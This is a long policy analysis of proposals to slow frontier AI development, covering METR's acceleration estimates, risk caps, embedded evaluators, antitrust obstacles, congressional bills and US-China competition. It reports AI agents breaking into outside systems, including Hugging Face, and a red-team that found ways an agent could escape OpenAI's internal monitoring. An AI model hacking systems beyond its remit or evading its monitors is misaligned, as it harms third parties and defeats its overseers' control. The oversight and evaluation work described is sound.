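METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving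 its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Nick's complaint was too strong, because people can measure the speed, though not yet precisely enough to enforce a law. If Congress set the limit at twice the old pace, a court could not tell from these figures whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

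A company would also have a lot of freedom in describing its own results. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. In a private version, the company's central estimate was also a little under two, but it called a higher figure "plausible", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out its doubts. If the legal limit had been two, a regulator who saw only the public version would have thought the company was comfortably within it.

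A rule could avoid this measurement by requiring a person to approve every experiment, but an engineer who approves hundreds of experiments a day isn't really judging any of them. A strict limit on automation would also slow safety research, since Anthropic's agents outperformed its researchers on a problem in AI supervision. Exempting safety research would bring back the labeling problem.

### A cap on assessed risk

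Speed matters only because it may be dangerous, so a government could limit the risk directly. Under a proposal by the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan borrowed, a company has to argue in a safety case that its risk is below the government's limit. Unlike the other limits, this one would let a company go faster if it made its models safer.

The cap would have to cover more than one model at a time. If each new model were allowed a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten models would carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and three companies with ten models each would carry about 26%. Even a good cap might leave a lot of danger, since the AI Futures Project judged that its limit would only cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

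Nobody can measure such a risk the way they measure electricity use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates its risks in words. The company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. It left automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models now did so well on the best tests that the scores were no longer very informative. It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so even an honest assessment made during those months would have been too optimistic.

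A less honest company could choose whatever assumptions put it under the cap. Weak evidence can also support a reassuring conclusion. In an earlier report, from February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to be much evidence about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

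It is hard to predict how much a risk cap would slow AI development. It might cause almost no delay if alignment research went well, but if nobody could make a convincing safety case for the next generation of models, it would amount to an indefinite ban on building them.

### What the detailed plans would let outsiders stop

Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators, then moves to coordination among democracies and finally to global coordination, though he does not insist on that order. In the second step, companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult.

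The November essay turns the first two steps into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risk each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government testers or licensed private ones could block a model's release and also its training.
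3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access like an employee's would work inside each company.
4. **A speed limit on full recursive self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

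Anthropic's framework of June 2026 was much weaker. It would require each frontier developer to hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The government could block or deter the deployment of a dangerous model, with fines based on the company's worldwide revenue and increased for repeated violations. But a power over deployment would not have covered the internal prototype behind the July attack. In November, Amodei extended the power to internal training, which would cover such a case.

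OpenAI has proposed a federal framework in which the evaluator could not block deployment. The government would learn more about a model than it does now, but the company would still decide whether to release it. There is a reasonable argument for withholding a veto, because evaluators make mistakes and one overcautious official could hold up a useful model. A government might also use a veto to punish a company it disliked. That is plausible, since a district court found in August that the Trump administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Anthropic's June framework includes safeguards against misuse of the blocking power.

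Unlike all of these, the AI Futures Project's scheme puts the burden of proof on the company, which must make a safety case showing that its work is safe enough. A tester with the power to block a model, by contrast, has to find something wrong with it. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, because inconclusive tests give the tester no grounds to intervene but also leave the company unable to make its safety case.

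Some critics think even the strongest of Amodei's principles rest on a mistake. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but thinks the safety standard Anthropic is urging on its rivals is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei replies to such critics that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The two sides disagree about whether careful engineering can make the risk very small, and choosing between a 60-day and a 90-day wait does little to settle that.

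### Evaluators modeled on bank supervisors

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. He considers this the key to verifying any pacing agreement. Unlike a visitor who only tests a finished model, an evaluator with access to the company's logs might be able to tell how much AI contributed to building it and whether the company began using it on day 3 of a 14-day wait.

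Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that relays a CNBC report, includes an objection from Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. Hill pointed out that government examiners at a large bank can order it to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force it to change its managers or, in an extreme case, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if an AI company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

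Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed that evaluators have no veto. He thought they could still be useful because they can find a risk the developer missed and put it on record before a release, so that the company at least has to make an informed decision. The November plan partly answers Hill by giving the blocking power to government or licensed testers. An embedded evaluator would not need a veto if they could report to somebody who had one, but under the voluntary arrangements of 2026 there was nobody with that power to report to.

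The bank precedent is also less reassuring than Amodei makes it sound. Hill acknowledged that supervisors had not prevented major bank failures, and that after each crisis people accused them of being too close to the banks. Continuous supervision is expensive, which favors large firms over small ones. Governments can also weaken it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank.

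### What outside reviewers could establish in 2026

A recent outside review at OpenAI gives some idea of what embedded evaluators could do. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read the company's internal code and documents, and that they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several ways an agent could in principle have escaped monitoring.

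With that much access, two people needed only three weeks to find weaknesses that OpenAI had not fixed. But they examined the system as it was on July 21, before OpenAI rebuilt much of it. *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (Collins, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, and that METR has not checked this. A one-time inspection goes out of date quickly at a company that changes its systems every few weeks, which is a good argument for having evaluators stay at the company.

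METR had much less access for its October review of Anthropic's misalignment risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, but their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason weakens as the models improve, so a conclusion like this soon goes out of date.

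METR's longest stay was at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews at the company, which has more than 5,000 people, and examined internal data on compute, staffing and test scores. This work produced the estimate of a doubled pace and changed some expert opinions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released, so people outside the company could not have seen it.

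Good access did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a law had required a pause at that threshold, the two readings might have led to opposite decisions.

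The public cannot judge between them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, since a report meant to help slow the race should not help rivals go faster, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. METR could at least say that material was redacted and describe in general terms what was missing. A government agency could read the full version without publishing it, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

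Critics also doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies that give them access, and some have accused Anthropic of recommending evaluators with conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks there, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, including the unflattering ones. METR's record in 2026 therefore doesn't look like that of a captured organization. But METR has no right to return, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism in ways outsiders can't see.

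OpenAI's arrangements show how much the host company still controls. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

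Bank supervision is a better model for keeping evaluators independent than for preventing failures. National banks in the United States must pay fees to the agency that examines them, and they cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Anthropic's June framework moves slightly in this direction by asking governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access, but it still leaves each developer to hire its own evaluators.

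## What would the US government have to do?

Bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business because Congress gave them that power. Nobody in the US government has a comparable power over the training of an AI model. To hold frontier companies to a slower pace, the government would need:

1. legal authority to set a limit;
2. legal cover for rival companies to coordinate, if they are to work out any of the limit among themselves;
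3. access to information about models that companies have not released;
4. technical staff who can interpret that information;
5. penalties large enough for a frontier company to notice.

The debate in Washington has mostly been about the second item, because antitrust law forbids many of the agreements that companies would need in order to slow down together.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

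The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among rivals, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without considering any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

A pact to slow AI development looks a lot like a limit on output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release only one new model a year each, people paying for ChatGPT would get less for their money, and switching to Claude would not help. A pact to limit research would take longer to affect customers, but the Justice Department has challenged one of those too. In 1969 it accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the accusation.

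Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, and it argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful in some industry has to persuade Congress rather than a judge.

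Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. A company may slow down by itself, even in the hope that others will follow, so Anthropic's 14-day wait raises no antitrust problem. Rivals can usually warn one another about a security flaw or help write a common safety test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying them. The legal risk is greatest when a company makes promises to rivals about when it will or won't train its next model, which is the kind of cooperation pacing needs most.

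AI companies can jointly ask the government for a limit without violating antitrust law. In *Noerr*, a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together even if their aim is to hurt a rival. That ruling covers the July statement, but it protects only lobbying. In 1990 the Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Their joint refusal was an illegal boycott even though it sought, and won, a change in public policy. By the same reasoning, AI companies could violate antitrust law if they all agreed to stop training until Congress passed a pause.

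### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the alleged agreement took place largely in public, on the day Amodei published his September essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded to it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, seems to share some of the insiders' fear. He said AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private agreements.

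The case looks weak on the public record. Rivals can share an opinion without having made an agreement, and none of the three men who answered Amodei promised to slow down. The harm is also hard to see, since OpenAI announced a large set of new products eleven days after the suit. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if private messages showed that the executives had settled terms beforehand, and they may get to look for such messages if the judge lets the case proceed. Nobody had reported a ruling by early December.

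Even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious, because successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for six months. Their losses would total $240 million, and the award would be $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

Amodei had anticipated this problem in September, when he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks among the companies "or at least" enabled them. He said the government would not need to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". Both can be right, because Altman was talking about giving outsiders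 confidence in OpenAI's safety, for instance by letting in evaluators. OpenAI can do that alone, but it would have to negotiate with Google to settle how long both will wait before training their next models. OpenAI later promised to develop voluntary standards with its rivals. If those standards ever include limits on speed, that promise is legally riskier than anything Altman wrote that day.

The waiver got a cold reception. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear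 more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. By October the companies had reportedly approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations. The administration dismissed the request as moat-digging, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such an exemption to the most powerful companies in history.

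### Guidance, an exemption or an order

The quickest remedy is guidance from the antitrust agencies. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC are already rewriting their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, last issued in 2000. In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit.

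Among the antitrust experts who answered a question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, the most common view was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. The paper gives no count of their answers. One contributor recalled a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials trade competition for safety at all, arguing that antitrust agencies have no expertise in safety and might next have to consider every other social goal. A third thought companies had already shown that they would not develop AI safely by themselves, and wanted regulation in advance instead. At least one was willing to consider a formal exemption.

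Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver implies. Gan points out that one existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees joint ventures and standard-setting bodies a rule-of-reason analysis. But the act is less useful than it sounds, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would.

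Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies for national defense. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies. To use it for AI, officials would have to argue that slowing development serves national defense. That argument is possible after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, but it would be a new use of the law.

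Congress could also write an exemption just for AI. It might allow talks about training schedules but not prices, require a government lawyer in the room, and expire after two years. The Chamber's contributors mostly doubted Congress would get this right, and one feared that advances in AI would soon make the rules obsolete. A more basic weakness is that an exemption would permit an agreement but not require one, so Meta could decline to join, and OpenAI could join and then leave when it fell behind.

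A government mandate avoids the antitrust problem. If a statute required every frontier developer to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, each company would comply separately, without any agreement between them. A mandate would also bind companies that would refuse to sign a pact, but it needs the support of Congress and the president. Amodei's November proposals mostly take this approach.

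### Voluntary access and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The Trump administration began with a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not require licensing, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This framework is presumably part of the existing monitoring that the July signers wanted to build on.

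On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that a system with these results is licensing in practice, whatever the executive order calls it.

The episode shows that the government can stop a model quickly. But export controls are an awkward way to control the pace of AI development. They apply to what a company sends abroad or shares with foreigners, including foreign staff in the United States, so they may not cover a company that trains a model in Texas for its own use. A court would also look for clear permission from Congress before letting an agency use a trade law to control research across the AI industry. In recent years the Supreme Court has struck down several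 policies because Congress had not clearly authorized them.

Companies also can't plan around a rule that hasn't been published. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). With a published limit, Anthropic would know what a model has to do to be held back and what evidence would get the hold lifted.

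### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that he ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They committed to four layers of control:

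1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and receives their reports.

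Deutscher observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that companies had already adopted several of these practices. The guardrails called for in the first layer had not stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike pre-release testing, though, the first layer applies during training. The fourth could matter too, since executives would find it harder to withhold information from a board committee that communicates directly with the auditors.

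The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually. They also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The White House has therefore encouraged meetings that can raise antitrust concerns, without giving the companies any legal protection for holding them.

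Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the accord and found that it would not slow them, because each would gain as much as before by going faster. Even if Congress made the four layers compulsory, each company would still choose its own speed. Better audits might reduce the danger, but the companies would offset part of the improvement by speeding up. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. Because the risk was lower, the companies would then raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability would end up at 66%. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, so their actual effect could be larger or smaller.

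| What a binding limit needs | What existed in early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export controls, used against two finished models | A law that covers training and internal use |
| Cover for coordination | Protection for lobbying; letters about specific plans; section 708, if the president chose to use it | New guidelines, or an order that makes an agreement unnecessary |
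| Information | Voluntary access before release; outside auditors under the accord; incident reports under California's SB 53 | A federal right to inspect unreleased models |
| Technical staff | A testing office in the Commerce Department | Examiners working continuously inside each company |
| Penalties | None in the accord | Fines or stop orders tied to a limit |

Staffing might be the easiest gap to close. It would take only 12 or 13 people in total to station a permanent team as large as the one METR sent to Anthropic at each of the five signatories that build frontier models. A real agency would also need lawyers, security staff and managers, and most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, much less than a frontier company would pay the same researchers. But Congress has exempted other agencies from the normal pay scale, and the cost would be trivial compared with what these companies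 spend on compute.

The government's lack of information is more of a political choice. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term.

### The case against a licensing agency

The administration believes that AI will transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that an agency with the power to delay it would do far more harm than good. Every new model would have to wait for approval from officials who knew less about it than its makers. Those officials would have reason to be slow, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would never hear about a cure that arrived a year late. Chinese companies would not have to wait for approval, and the rules would protect the industry's leaders from smaller rivals, which is the concern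 behind Ferguson's suspicion and the "moat-digging" remark. Trump has gone further, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asking why executives would want rules that, "if strongly implemented", would bankrupt them.

On this view, responsibility should stay with the companies, which understand their models best and lose customers when something goes wrong. Huang said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, would also leave the pace of development to the companies. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), but he ruled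 out a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge over China.

The point about delay is serious. Nobody can say how many people would go without a treatment if frontier development slowed, and an official could avoid causing accidents by never approving anything. The case for letting companies police themselves is much weaker. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. Customers may punish a company for a break-in, but not for a catastrophe that kills them, and most victims of a serious failure might never have been its customers.

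Johnson tells companies to slow down if they want to, but the administration opposes the antitrust exemption they say they need to slow down together. Each company would therefore have to slow down alone, which in Gan's model achieves much less than a common rule.

In June, Anthropic lost the use of its two best products for 19 days under a procedure with no published standard, which further complicates the administration's position. Companies in that position face the delay and uncertainty that critics of licensing complain about, without the written criteria and right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally include. An administration that wants to keep the power to pull a model has a better argument against creating a large agency than against passing a law.

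Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, are generally suspicious of regulators but do not oppose every federal law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, reviewed a framework for frontier AI from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and wrote that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry if it replaced state rules. He thinks other digital technologies have shown that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Anthropic, for example, can't practically train one Claude for California and another for New York, so it has to satisfy the strictest state requirements, and a legislature that represents a tenth of the population can end up setting policy for the whole country.

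People who want much stronger rules share part of this view. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. The two sides disagree about what should replace the state laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without a comparable replacement, the government would know less about frontier models than it does now. A supporter of limited government might accept that, reasoning that courts can deal with harm after it happens. That approach works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it works badly for the loss of control that the July signers fear, which might leave nobody to sue and no damages to collect.

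The strongest part of the libertarian argument is the risk that the government would abuse its power, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates. An independent agency with narrow written criteria would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### Bills in Congress

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Grassley) | Protect employees who report violations or serious dangers | None directly; Congress would learn more |
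| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Require developers to submit their most advanced models to federal testing | Could delay releases |
| House draft on state AI laws | Override state laws for three years | None; might remove existing duties |
| Bernie Sanders's call for emergency action | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Would stop frontier development |

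Hawley, who would never give AI companies an antitrust exemption, also introduced the bill that comes closest to licensing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and forbid companies to deploy a model without taking part. Hawley distrusts the companies, so he wants the government to test their models and doesn't want the companies negotiating with one another.

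The bill would provide legal authority, information and staff, and it sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so at the minimum rate it could ignore the law for about half a percent of its revenue. The prohibition covers deployment but not training or internal use, and Anthropic's June framework has the same gap.

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, is the only one of these sponsors asking for a halt. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he declared a national emergency over AI and urged both chambers to take "immediate and bold action". His proposal goes far beyond what the July signers or Amodei asked for, but it might help them because a 90-day wait looks moderate compared with a ban.

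Congress did very little before the November elections. In late September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one about AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted immediate, decisive action, but most members left town that month to campaign. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

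### Public support and the president's veto

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll quoted by Newsweek, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

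People can support guardrails without supporting slower development. A parent worried about chatbots, an actor worried about copyright and an engineer worried about runaway AI research would all say yes to the question, but a law could satisfy the first two without slowing development. In the same poll, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Those leaders are now among the best-known advocates of a limit, so their support may not win over many voters. However, the voters who distrust them most may also be the most eager to see someone else in charge.

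The elections improved the prospects for a federal AI law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that the Democrats' gains could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Oversight may come first, because a committee chair can demand documents and summon executives without the president's signature. Congress could use that power to get the administration's secret testing framework.

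Legislation is harder because Trump can veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A pacing law would therefore need dozens of Republican votes while Trump remains opposed, and his term lasts until January 2029. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opening for light-touch rules that address the main concerns and that the president might sign. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert interviewed by Newsweek, sees support in both parties for independent testing and for reports on safety frameworks and incidents. Such a law would give the government better information and some of the staff it needs, but it would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

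Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, like those Congress created after the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. She would require embedded independent reviewers before the commission reports. That would be wise, because the commission's work could take longer than the six to twelve months covered by Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents. Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 and did not pass the main law based on its work until December 2004.

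The president could act much sooner than Congress. Without a new law, he could sponsor a section 708 agreement, tell the Justice Department to answer requests for review letters quickly, and publish the standard that his officials use to hold back a model. He has shown no sign of wanting to slow the industry. But he signed an accord that mentions future "laws or regulations", so he could support a modest bill without disowning anything he has signed.

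## Could limits hold between the United States and China?

A US law could slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba. Many people in Washington think this is reason enough not to slow down. Trump makes a similar point when he says, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After the Future of Life Institute called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The think tank cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who has a roadmap toward superintelligence and plans to invest more than $53 billion.

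### How far behind China is

Estimates put Chinese developers some months behind US developers. Doctorow's figure for Chinese open-weight models is four months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pact between two rival powers using an AI Futures Project scenario that assumes a lead of four to eight months. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. Doctorow also compares only published models, and the leading US companies have stronger ones they have not released, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, a developer six months behind today has as much to catch up on as one that was a year behind in 2025.

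Open-weight models weaken any purely American limit. Customers tired of waiting for the next Claude could download a Chinese model. Chinese developers can also train models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts this among the reasons a lead is hard to keep. But publishing a model shows everyone how good it is. A government planning to surprise its rival would keep its best models secret, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took the number of open-weight models in 2025 as a sign that no full race between countries had begun.

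If Chinese developers get much of their progress by copying, an American slowdown would slow them too. Gan assumes that copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so a follower has less and less to copy as it approaches a leader that has stopped. Let *u* be the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. At a constant research speed, the follower then needs this many times its original lag to catch up:

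(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

With no copying, the multiplier is 1, and a country six months behind catches up in six months. If copying supplies four fifths of its progress, *u* is about 4, the multiplier is about 2, and catching up takes a year. Gan derives the four fifths from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers copy. On these assumptions, the United States could stop entirely for several months without losing its lead, but not for several years.

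### What the two governments have said

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, match almost word for word, except that only the White House uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence". An incident channel could be useful if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way they broke into Hugging Face, because Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

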